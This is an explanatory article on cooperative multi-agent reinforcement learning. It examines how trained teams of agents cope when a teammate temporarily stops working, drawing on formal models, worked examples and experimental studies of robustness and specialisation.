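# How cooperative learning agents adapt when a teammate temporarily leaves the joint task

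## What does it mean for a teammate to leave the joint task for a while?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial decision-makers learn by trial and error to do a task together. Its applications include path planning, self-driving cars, warehouses and voltage control in power networks.

The field grew out of reinforcement learning with a single learner. An agent, or learned decision-maker, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the agent does not know the best actions in advance and has to discover them by trying. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action.

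In a cooperative team, each agent has its own policy and local observations, which cover only part of the scene. All agents learn to maximise one shared score, the team reward. An episode is one run of the task, from the start until completion or a time limit, and training consists of many episodes.

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information about the whole team, such as the true state of the environment or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it has observed itself. A common approach is to train a critic, a second network that predicts future team reward, and use it to judge whether an action was better or worse than expected. In a warehouse simulator, the critic can receive the position of every robot, but the robots on the real floor have only their own sensors and no critic.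 Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, remarks that nobody has formally defined the scheme, and counts as centralised any information that the agents will lack during execution.

### The formal model

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions, "partially observable" that no agent sees the whole state, and "decentralised" that each agent chooses for itself. The model is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ with these parts:

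- I is the finite set of agents, n in number.
- S is the set of states, together with a probability distribution b₀ over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the team reward for joint action a in state s.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
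- O(o, a, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after joint action a has led to state s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward.

Let hᵢ stand for the history of agent i, i.e. the record of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of action aᵢ after that history, and the joint policy π is the set of all n policies. Training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected value of

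R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁),

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the joint action at step t. Some researchers let policies depend on the latest observation alone. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory, and an absence is a case in point: unless the latest observation happens to show that a teammate is out, only a memory can reveal that it has not moved for thirty steps.

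The set of agents I stays the same throughout the task, and the tuple has no entry for a teammate that leaves. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds the set of agents that take part at each time step. An agent outside that set makes no decision and performs a null action. The paper covers teams whose members start and stop at different times, such as a scouting robot that works before the delivery robot sets out, so each agent takes part for a single interval and does not return.

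A teammate is temporarily absent from step t₁ to step t₂ if it takes part in the joint task before t₁, performs only the null action from t₁ until just before t₂, and takes part again from t₂ onward. It may do something else in the meantime, such as charge its battery, as long as it does nothing for the joint task.

### What does not count as an absence

Absence is most similar to turnover, in which an agent joins or leaves the team for good. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) make this distinction in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*. In their analysis, turnover breaks the assumption of a fixed set of agents, while absence only complicates it and makes it harder to tell which agent earned the reward. Both occur in open teams, whose membership can change during the task.

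Much of the experimental work concerns turnover. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting*, for example, Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026) train drones to collect readings from ground sensors and permanently remove some of the drones mid-mission. The remaining drones have to divide up the unfinished work, as they would during a temporary absence. But they never have to hand any of it back, and no drone returns to find another already visiting its sensors. A good result on permanent loss is therefore evidence that a team can adapt to a teammate's departure, but not that it can adapt to the teammate's return.

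A one-step fault is too short to count as leaving the joint task. If a robot's motor skips a single command, the robot is working again before its teammates could usefully reorganize, so they usually do best to carry on.

A hostile teammate differs from an absent one because it acts against the team's interest. Learning to guard against sabotage does not by itself teach agents to do a missing teammate's job. Research on robustness treats hostile teammates separately, and *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) lists them as one line of work, alongside disturbed observations and messages and uncertainty about the environment.

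In practice, a slow teammate is the hardest case to distinguish from an absent one. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) discusses slow teammates under asynchronous execution, where agents act at different rates because of their hardware, workload or communication delays. Slowness and absence can look identical for the first few steps, but a slow teammate is still working to finish what it began, so an agent that steps in may only duplicate the effort.

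One practical answer is to stop counting on a teammate who has not been seen for a set time. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated kitchen for testing how well agents cooperate with partners they have not trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reproduces a program that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote for this kitchen. When the program works out which ingredients to fetch, it leaves out those the partner was last seen carrying. If it does not see the partner again within 20 time steps, it puts those ingredients back on the list. The program applies the same rule whether the partner is late or gone, so it never needs to determine which. If the partner is gone, the program can lose up to 20 steps waiting for those ingredients.

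### Two robots and two stations

A small invented example makes the trade-offs concrete. Two robots serve two stations in a workshop, and the team earns reward only for items that have passed through both. Time runs in blocks of ten steps. The robots can divide the work in either of two ways, with these team rewards per block:

| Arrangement | Both robots present | One robot absent |
|---|---|---|
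| Each robot keeps to its own station | 10 | 0 |
| Each robot works flexibly between the stations | 8 | 5 |

The first arrangement is more productive as long as nobody leaves, because no robot spends time travelling. When one robot is absent, a robot that keeps to its own station completes nothing, while a robot that covers both stations still produces 5. A robot in the first arrangement can switch to covering both stations, but the changeover causes a one-time loss of 10 units of the team's work. A robot that already works flexibly avoids this loss.

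A robot's role is the share of the work it usually does. A takeover is when one robot leaves and the other starts to serve the absent robot's station, and a hand-back is when the first robot returns and resumes serving that station. Normal performance is what the team earns when every member is present and working, which here is 10 or 8 per block, depending on the arrangement.

### Four properties of an absence

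A teammate's absence may be visible or silent, which affects how the remaining agents can respond. It is visible if the others are told about it or can observe it directly. For example, in Lamenza and colleagues' work on permanent loss, drones share their positions over a reliable link, and a drone that fails disappears from the others' observations at once. When an absence is silent, the agents must infer from behaviour, or from its effects, that a teammate has stopped.

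*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a widely used set of combat tasks based on a video game, includes a permanent version of the silent case, a teammate's death. An agent observes a teammate only if the teammate is alive and within sight range, so it can't distinguish a dead teammate from a distant one. In the workshop, the only sign of a silent absence might be a growing pile of half-finished items.

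A lack of communication can also increase the computation agents need. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019) study simulated firefighters that cannot communicate in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*. These agents choose actions by simulating the future instead of learning a policy from rewards, but they face the same uncertainty about who is present. If each firefighter tracked whether every neighbour was present or absent, 40 neighbours would multiply the number of possible states by 2⁴⁰, or more than a trillion.

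Whether the absent teammate's body is still in the way also matters. A firefighter in that simulation leaves the scene to refill its tank. In Saleh Abadi and Soh's wildfire simulation, agents never move. One that is recharging stays on its square and can only do nothing, but it doesn't get in the others' way.

In a narrow space, a teammate that stops working but stays in place differs from one that leaves, because it obstructs the others. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) had three physical robots dig pellets out of a tunnel wide enough for two, while a fourth sat switched off crosswise in the middle. The three had no information about the obstacle and had to infer it from where they collided. The fourth robot was off from the beginning, so this is strictly a standing fault, not an absence. The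 three working robots also take breaks in a home area outside the tunnel. These breaks are true absences, and they can help the team by easing congestion.

Those breaks last a fixed time, whereas the firefighters' refills vary in length. Refills take two steps on average, but a teammate that knew this average still wouldn't know how long a particular refill would last. In the workshop, the length of an absence determines whether a takeover is worthwhile. Suppose the robots have been keeping to their own stations when one leaves, and ignore any reward lost by changing back. Over an absence of k blocks, a robot that stays put earns 0 and one that changes over earns 5k − 10. Changing over therefore loses 5 if the absence lasts one block, breaks even at two, and gains 5 at three. A robot that knows the length can do this calculation, but one that doesn't must either change over early and risk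 a net loss, or wait and miss reward it could have earned.

Finally, some tasks allow one agent to finish alone, while others need two or more. The original Overcooked, the cooking game that OvercookedV2 builds on, has kitchens of both kinds. In the "asymmetric advantages" layout, the two cooks work in separate areas and each can complete the whole cooking process alone, according to *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023). *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes the "forced coordination" layout, where one cook can reach only the onions and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving point. If either cook leaves, the other can't take over and can at most prepare for its return.

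Larger teams can instead need a minimum number of agents to make progress. In the firefighting problem of Eck and colleagues, small, large and huge fires shrink only when at least 10, 20 or 30 agents respectively fight them together, so one agent leaving to refill can make the efforts of everyone else at that fire useless.

A trained agent may not finish a task alone even when the task allows it. Gessler and colleagues tested publicly available trained agents in the simplest Overcooked kitchen, where either cook can perform every step of making onion soup. When a human partner did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents often stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Because the partner was still present, this does not show how agents respond to absence, but it does show that an agent may fail to take steps that it could perform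 itself.

### Trained with everyone present

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues wrote that research on cooperative teams had mostly kept to simple, static and closed settings. Work on changing teams has grown since then, but the simpler settings are still common. Hu and colleagues note that methods based on centralised training typically require a fixed set of agents and often struggle when the population changes after training. In October 2026, Qiao and colleagues described it as common practice for all agents to take part in training at the same time.

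The central question is whether a trained team can cope with an absence or has learned to assume that there will be none. Only an absence can reveal this, because two workshop robots that earn 10 per block together get the same score whether each is ready to cover both stations when necessary or has never left its own. A full test also has to continue after the teammate returns, because *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasizes that holding up during a disturbance (robustness) and recovering from it (resilience) are separate abilities.

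## Why would a trained team come to depend on every member being present?

A trained team can depend on every member for two reasons. First, if a teammate always does its part during training, an agent never learns what to do when that teammate stops. Second, a specialised division of labour may still earn the most reward overall, even if it fails when anyone leaves. Giving agents the missing experience need not reduce normal performance, but giving up specialisation lowers reward whenever everyone is present.

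### Missing experience

Reinforcement learning shapes a policy through the situations that occur in training. In any other situation, the network still produces an action, but it has had no rewards from which to learn whether that action is good. According to *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025), most successful multi-agent methods rest on the fundamental assumption that agents reliably execute their actions. Training under that assumption leaves out situations in which a teammate has stopped.

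*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a small experiment in which two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons on a 10 × 10 grid. The team loses 1 point per step and gains 5 per button, and the episode ends once the agents have touched both. Each agent observes only its own position. The researchers trained the pair with QMIX, a widely used method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values into one estimate of the team's future reward. The pair completed the task when both agents were working. The researchers then froze one agent for a whole episode, a silent loss with no return. The other agent took the shortest path to its own button, then wandered about without trying to reach the second.

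Zhao and colleagues attribute this dependence to an excessive reliance on cooperation. Relying on the partner did not improve the team's score, though. Every step carries a penalty of 1 wherever the agent walks, so an agent that had pressed its own button could head for the other without any extra penalty. It could also infer that its partner had failed. The starting positions and the buttons never change, so a working partner that takes the shortest path always needs the same number of steps, and a game that runs longer is a sign that something is wrong. The agent had little opportunity to learn this, because once both agents played well, the episode ended as soon as the slower one reached its button. When the researchers included crashes in training, the working agent went on to press both buttons.

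A combat task in the same paper shows a similar gap. Eight long-range units fight a mixed group that includes five short-range attackers. The QMIX team learned only to attack continuously, which wins when all eight units function. When some units were out of control and acting at random, the rest would have done better if some had lured the short-range attackers away while the others concentrated their fire, a tactic that training had never required.

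Gessler and colleagues tested how much of an agent's trouble with partners it had not trained with comes from missing experience. They added the kinds of states that such partners might cause to the agent's training, and concluded that poor coverage of states explained most of the failures in the original Overcooked. In their own OvercookedV2, where the cooks hold different information, even exhaustive coverage was not enough. Absences may well differ in a similar way. Practice could be enough when the agent can see that a teammate has left, but when it can't, it also has to infer what has happened.

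Average reward in training cannot expose such gaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) therefore borrowed unit testing from software engineering. Designers think up unusual partner behaviour and unusual states, then check whether the agent responds reasonably to each one. A partner that stops working would be an obvious case to test.

### When specialisation pays

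In the workshop with two stations, suppose that one robot is absent in any given block with probability p, and that the two are never absent together. If each robot always keeps to its own station, the team earns 10(1 − p) per block on average. If the robots always work flexibly, it earns 8(1 − p) + 5p. The two arrangements are equal when

10 − 10p = 8 − 3p, that is, when p = 2/7, or about 29%.

Another team could keep to its stations while both robots are present, notice any absence at once and switch at no cost. It would earn 10(1 − p) + 5p.

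| Absence probability p | Own stations | Always flexible | Notices and switches at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| 2/7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

If the teammate is absent in fewer than 2/7 of blocks, a fixed arrangement that depends on the teammate is better than one that does not. For example, a team that trained with an absence in every tenth block, and could not detect absences, should still specialise, even though it would score zero in those blocks. So a collapse when a member stops does not prove that training went wrong.

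The switching team earns 5p more than the specialised team and 2(1 − p) more than the flexible one, so it beats both for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Its lead over the better of those two teams is largest at p = 2/7, at about 1.4 per block. The specialised team lacks a way to detect the absence and respond to it.

Switching usually carries a penalty, which in the workshop is 10 units per changeover. If absences last L blocks on average, a new one begins in a fraction p/L of all blocks, and the switching team earns 10 − 5p − 10p/L, ignoring any loss from changing back. At p = 0.1, this is 8.5 for one-block absences and 9.3 for absences that average five blocks, compared with 9 for the team that never switches. Two workshops with the same p can therefore need different policies, because shorter absences mean more changeovers.

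The example simply assumes that specialists are more productive. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, worked out when this should be so. They estimate how much faster a second agent would make the work if both agents did the whole job side by side:

S = 1 / Σᵢ (fᵢ / sᵢ),

where fᵢ is the share of the time that subtask i takes and sᵢ is the speed-up of that subtask from having a second agent. If two agents can do the subtask at once, sᵢ is 2. If they have to share a single pot or a narrow passage, it is 1. When half of the time goes on a subtask with such a bottleneck, S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33, so the second generalist adds only a third to the team's speed. The lower S is, the more the agents should gain by dividing up the subtasks.

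The researchers then trained pairs of cooks in 3,200 Overcooked kitchens and compared what the two cooks in each pair did. About 75% of the best-performing pairs leaned towards specialisation, and 49% specialised almost completely. As predicted, pairs specialised less where S was higher, with a correlation of −0.49. In a smaller experiment that held kitchen size constant, the correlation was stronger, at −0.67.

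As the number of possible states grew, agents specialised even where generalists would in theory have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising makes learning easier, since each agent has fewer paths and workstations to explore. In these cases the team becomes vulnerable to losing a specialist without becoming more productive. Specialisation also adds to the gaps in agents' experience, because a cook that never serves soup in training gets no practice at it. The experiments did not remove a cook, so they show how pairs divided the work but not how much performance would have dropped if one had left.

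Agents that can see more of their surroundings may have less need for fixed roles. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) compares teams whose agents have separate networks with teams whose agents share one. In a task with several goals to capture, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the agents' sensing range grew. Agents that share a network can still act differently if each sees enough to infer its role. Such an agent could in principle infer a new role when a teammate leaves, but the experiment did not test this.

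### Measuring dependence

Team reward is a poor measure of how much teammates depend on each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counts how often one agent's action makes another's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. It calls such an exchange constructive if the object ends up in a finished soup and the cooks did not merely pass it back and forth. Agents trained with two methods, COLE and HSP, were each paired with a copy of themselves in a kitchen where one cook can do everything. Both pairs earned a team reward of 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and the HSP pair 1.8.

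Biswas and colleagues regard a low count as a sign of weak cooperation. For a team that may lose a member, it could be an advantage, since fewer of its soups involve both cooks. But the count only measures how the cooks happened to work, and a cook that often receives onions from its partner may still be able to fetch them itself.

A more general measure comes from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity X is H(X) = −Σ Pr(x) log Pr(x), which expresses how uncertain its value is; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Total correlation is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

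C = H(X¹) + … + H(Xᴺ) − H(X),

where Xⁱ is the path of agent i, meaning its sequence of states and actions, and X is the path of the whole team.

Suppose two robots must pass through two narrow valleys, and the team succeeds only if they choose different ones. They toss one shared coin. On heads, robot 1 takes the top valley and robot 2 the bottom, and on tails they do the reverse. Each robot's choice alone is a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has only two equally likely outcomes, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit, and C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If each robot tossed its own coin, the pair would have four equally likely outcomes, so the joint entropy would be 2 bits and C would be 0. C is also 0 if robot 1 always takes the top valley and robot 2 always the bottom, because all the entropies are then 0, even though the team always succeeds.

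Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, use total correlation to limit the damage when communication fails. In their setting the agents normally share their states at every step and choose a joint action together. When the link breaks, each agent carries on with imagined teammates:

1. It starts from the last states and actions that its teammates reported.
2. It uses a model of the environment to draw a plausible next state for each teammate.
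3. It feeds its own true state and these imagined states into the joint policy, and draws an action for the whole team.
4. It carries out its own part of that action, then returns to step 2.

When the link comes back, the agents replace the imagined states with real ones.

Let v_full be the probability that the team succeeds with full communication, and v_img the probability that it succeeds with imagined teammates. Karabag and colleagues prove that

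v_img ≥ v_full − √(1 − e^(−C)),

with C in natural units, in which 1 bit is 0.693. The bound works because C is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the team's paths with full communication and its paths with none. For the robots with the shared coin, v_full is 1 and the square root is 0.71, so the bound guarantees success at least 29% of the time. In fact each robot would toss an imaginary coin of its own and they would choose different valleys half the time. If the link fails independently at each step with probability q, then qC takes the place of C and the guarantee improves.

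The researchers also search for policies with low total correlation by rewarding success and penalising both long paths and an upper estimate of that correlation. In a simulated task with two valleys, a standard policy sent both robots through the shorter one, where they had to take turns. It succeeded with probability 0.99 with communication and 0.82 without. The low-correlation policy sent them through separate valleys and succeeded with probability 0.97 either way, so making the robots more independent lowered normal performance by 0.02.

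All of this concerns teammates who keep acting but cannot communicate, and it applies poorly to teammates who stop acting. If each workshop robot follows a fixed routine at its own station, total correlation is 0, and the bound correctly implies that losing the radio will not lower the probability of success. Losing a robot, however, still cuts the reward from 10 to 0. The bound does not account for this loss because it assumes that each agent, taken alone, keeps behaving as it did before. If a robot stands still where its policy would always have moved it, the divergence is infinite, and the bound guarantees only that the probability of success is at least v_full − 1, which is never more than 0.

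Imagined teammates can even do harm here. In the two-button task, an imagined partner would walk to its own button and press it, so the working agent would have no reason to go to that button itself.

Low total correlation could still help with timing. If a robot pauses in a shared valley, it may block the other or disrupt the order in which they pass. If the robots use separate valleys, one can finish its journey while the other is away, and the absent robot can finish when it returns. Karabag and colleagues did not test such a pause, but the reasoning suggests that low-correlation teams suffer less from disrupted coordination when a member leaves, though they are affected just as much by the work that member leaves undone.

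A single figure for the team also doesn't show who depends on whom. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) addresses this for teams in which only some agents can communicate at a time. In its example with three robots, two that swap places need to hear from each other, while the third can ignore both. The paper replaces total correlation with a measure that depends on which agents are allowed to communicate. A measure for absences would need similar detail, because losing one teammate may matter far more than losing another.

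The most direct way to measure dependence is to remove a teammate and compare the team's reward with the most the remaining agents could have earned. When a specialised workshop robot leaves, the team loses 10 in reward per block. Of that loss, 5 is unavoidable because one robot covering both stations produces only 5, and the other 5 comes from the team's dependence on the missing robot.

### Training dependence away

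Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, try to reduce dependence during training without simulating any failures. Their method, MIR3, penalises agents for letting their actions depend heavily on what they have observed. Mutual information, which is total correlation for just two quantities, measures this:

I(h; a) = H(a) − H(a | h),

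where h stands for the agents' histories and a for their actions. It is 0 if knowing the history does not help to predict the action. At each step the agents learn from r − λI(h; a) in place of the team reward r, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Since the exact value is too hard to compute, a separate network learns an upper estimate of it from recorded play.

Li and colleagues reason that a malfunctioning teammate affects the others through their histories, so agents that react less to their histories are harder to disrupt. Some earlier methods do the opposite and reward mutual information between agents to improve coordination. Li and colleagues warn that this may let one agent's failure spread. They prove that their penalty raises a lower limit on performance under attack, but the proof assumes that attacks lead to all histories equally often, which they acknowledge may not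 hold in practice.

Most of the tests used a hostile teammate that had learned to minimise the team's reward. MIR3 held up better than the compared methods on six StarCraft tasks, and it did not reduce performance when there was no attacker. With ten small physical robots trying to gather in one place, it received 14.29% more reward than the best alternative. The test closest to an absence simulated brief faults by making each agent repeat its previous action with probability 0.3 at every step. MIR3 also did better in this test than the same training without the penalty.

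Too strong a penalty destroys coordination. In tests of different penalty strengths (λ) on one StarCraft task, values up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the team more robust and slightly improved its normal performance. At higher values, the agents could not use their histories, and performance collapsed with and without an attacker.

The experiments did not include a teammate that stops, and there are reasons to doubt that the penalty would help much. A robot that never leaves its own station has a mutual information of 0, so the penalty does nothing to make it more flexible. A robot that covers both stations only when its teammate is out must base its actions on its history. If absences occur in 10% of blocks, that choice alone accounts for 0.47 bits of mutual information, which the penalty discourages. With a small λ, switching would still be worthwhile if the robot had encountered absences in training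 and earned reward for responding to them.

MIR3, however, trains with every agent working, so neither the reward nor the penalty teaches an agent how to respond when a teammate stops. The penalty can still keep an agent close to its usual actions when something strange happens. Li and colleagues give the example of advancing and attacking in StarCraft, which is useful whatever a teammate does. In the workshop, a robot's usual action is to stay at its own station, which earns nothing when the other robot is gone.

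## How much do ordinary teams lose when a member stops?

In the tests that most resemble a teammate's absence, teams with no special preparation ranged from losing nothing to failing the task completely. A relay of four robot arms succeeded at least as often as before when one arm froze for less than a second. Zhao and colleagues' pair of agents failed the two-button task when one agent stayed frozen for the whole episode. There is little evidence on the cases in between, because most experiments on ordinary teams use milder disturbances, such as noisy sensors or an occasional wrong action.

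### Measuring the loss

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines both properties as averages of the team's discounted reward:

J_robust(π) = E_u E_s₀ [ Σ γᵗrₜ ], summed from t = 0 with disturbance u active,

J_resilience(π) = E_u E_s_u [ Σ γᵗrₜ ], summed from t = t_u with no disturbance.

E is the average over disturbances and starting states. In the first formula, the team begins in an ordinary starting state s₀ and the disturbance lasts for the whole episode. In the second, the team begins at step t_u in the state s_u where the disturbance left it, and everything works normally from then on.

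An absence starts and ends within an episode, so it is more useful to compare the team with itself on a day when nobody leaves. Let r̄ₜ be the average reward at step t with every member present and rₜ the reward when a teammate is away from t₁ to t₂. Leaving out the discount, the two losses are:

- lost while the teammate is away: the sum of r̄ₜ − rₜ from t₁ to t₂ − 1
- lost after it returns: the sum of r̄ₜ − rₜ from t₂ to the end of the episode

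In the workshop with two stations, suppose that changing back after an absence loses another 10 units, just as changing over does. The remaining robot can either stay at its own station or cover both until its teammate returns:

| Length of absence | Response | Lost while away | Lost after return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | Stays at its own station | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 blocks | Covers both, then changes back | 25 | 10 | 35 |
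| 6 blocks | Stays at its own station | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 blocks | Covers both, then changes back | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The robot that covers both stations does better until its teammate returns, but it loses more over all three blocks. A test that ended when the teammate returned would rank the two responses in the wrong order.

A team can also fail to recover when a disturbance leaves it in a position that looks easy. In one case from the study, two simulated drones flew to a shared goal past obstacles that the researchers had made larger and more numerous, and still arrived with minor collisions. The researchers then removed the extra obstacles and restarted the drones from a state close to the goal. One drone accelerated too fast, overshot and had to turn back, and both struggled to hold their position because they had learned to approach from further away. A returning teammate may likewise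 find the task in a state that never came up in training, such as a workshop with a large pile of half-finished items at one station.

However, restarting from a disturbed state differs from a real return because a new episode clears any memory the agents have. The study's default agents have none to begin with. The test can show whether a team copes with the pile of items, but not whether a robot that took over a station gives it back, since it has no record of the takeover after the restart.

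### 82,620 experiments with milder disturbances

The same study is the broadest test of ordinary teams. It covers 18 tasks in four areas: pairs of robot hands, groups of drones, road traffic and voltage control in power networks. The researchers used three common algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version on every task with five random seeds, producing 3,060 teams. Each team took 27 tests, one without a disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

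Of the 13 disturbances, six alter what agents observe, six alter their actions, and one changes the environment, such as the weight of objects. The observation and action disturbances can be random, chosen to do the most harm at each step, or learned by an attacker. Each of these affects either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

None of the 13 makes an agent stop completely. In the tests that disturb one agent's actions, the agent generally follows a disturbed policy with weight 0.2 and its own policy with weight 0.8, so it still does most of its job. If the policy is chosen independently at each step, a run of disturbed steps lasts 1.25 steps on average, and the chance that ten given steps in a row are all disturbed is about one in ten million. The paper's appendix describes one exception, in which a single agent always follows a learned harmful policy, but this tests sabotage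 rather than absence.

Under mild disturbances, teams that did better in normal conditions also tended to be more robust and resilient. When the environment changed, for instance, performance in normal conditions correlated with robustness at above 0.88 and with resilience at above 0.95. This link weakened steadily as disturbances did more damage, with a correlation between damage and weakening of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Losing a member severely damages a specialised team, so if the trend extends to absences, a high score in normal conditions does little to predict how such a team will cope.

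Robustness to one kind of disturbance also transferred poorly to others. Teams that coped well with disturbed actions did not reliably cope with disturbed observations or a changed environment, and teams that withstood a small disturbance to every agent could fail when a larger one hit a single agent. The paper calls these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but its statistics show only that correlations between kinds are significantly lower than correlations within a kind. An absence affects one agent and its actions, so a team's record with noisy sensors, or with small errors by every agent, is weak evidence about what happens when one member stops.

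The three algorithms did about equally well overall but had different weaknesses. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. The researchers attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to agents' actions throughout training, whereas policies trained with the other two become more predictable as they improve. But training with slightly noisy teammates gives agents no practice at working without one.

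### Training choices that helped or hurt

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a training setting had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Three changes generally improved normal performance, robustness and resilience:

- keeping the best version of the team from any point in training, which the researchers call early stopping, instead of the last version
- letting the critic learn faster than the policies
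- using Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that still passes on a weak signal where the standard ReLU passes on none

More exploration during training also helped MAPPO and HAPPO. Three common practices were harmful on average: parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network; generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which estimates how much better an action was than expected; and PopArt, which rescales the rewards that the critic learns to predict.

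With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These figures probably overstate what a new team would gain, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. They also applied those settings to teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, and the three scores rose by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. This partly addresses the concern, although the tasks were the same.

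Early stopping has a similar problem, because the researchers added up each checkpoint's test scores for normal performance, robustness and resilience, and kept the version with the highest total. The 13.62% improvement in robustness therefore comes partly from choosing the version by its scores on the same test. A designer could also prepare a team for absences this way, by removing a teammate at each checkpoint and keeping the version that performs best, but would then need different absences for the final test.

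Some of the advice changes when several settings change together. The researchers fitted a regression to see which effects carried over from single changes to the best combinations. A positive weight means that the effect of a choice in a given task tended to persist:

| Training choice | Average effect alone | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt off | Helped | 2.05 |
| One network for all agents | Hurt | 0.89 |
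| Faster critic | Helped | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Helped | −0.24 |
| GAE off | Helped | −0.57 |

The benefits of Leaky ReLU and of turning off GAE did not carry over. Sharing a network helped in the traffic tasks, where agents have similar observations and goals, and the paper recommends it for such teams.

Sharing a network could matter more when a teammate is absent than these results suggest. The researchers suspect that a shared network is easier to disrupt because it is built on the assumption that every agent follows the same policy. But a shared network is trained on every agent's experience, so it may already contain the skills for an absent teammate's role. None of the 13 disturbances tests whether an agent would use those skills at the right moment.

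### A partner that never moves

Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, includes a test much closer to a teammate's absence. Researchers train a group of agents in a game and then place some of them among unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes seven kitchens based on Overcooked, five of which have a scenario where one cook never moves or helps. In three of these kitchens, the trained agent has no other partner and must make the whole dish. In the other two, five or eight trained agents share the kitchen with one motionless cook. The kitchen where neither cook can serve a dish alone has no such scenario.

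The trained agent can see the motionless cook when it is within view, but has to infer that it won't help. In the smallest kitchen, the idle cook also blocks one of the ingredient sources, so the agent has to use those that remain. The cook is idle from the first step to the last, so the scenario tests a constant fault, with no departure or return.

Scores in the cooking games were very close to those of an agent that acts at random, and Agapiou and colleagues warn against reading much into them. Earlier work on Overcooked usually gave agents a small extra reward during training for useful intermediate steps at the cooking pot. The Melting Pot researchers left this out to treat all their games alike, which made it very hard for agents to discover how to cook. In four of the five kitchens, even agents that had trained directly with the motionless partner for a billion steps did no better than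 random.

The first version of the collection had the same difficulty. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, found that no agent beat random play in the kitchens, even with the partners it had trained with. An agent that cannot make soup with a working partner has no performance to lose when the partner stands still, so neither set of scores measures dependence on a partner. The scenario would still be a good test for agents that have learned to cook, and the simulator has a setting that turns on the extra training reward.

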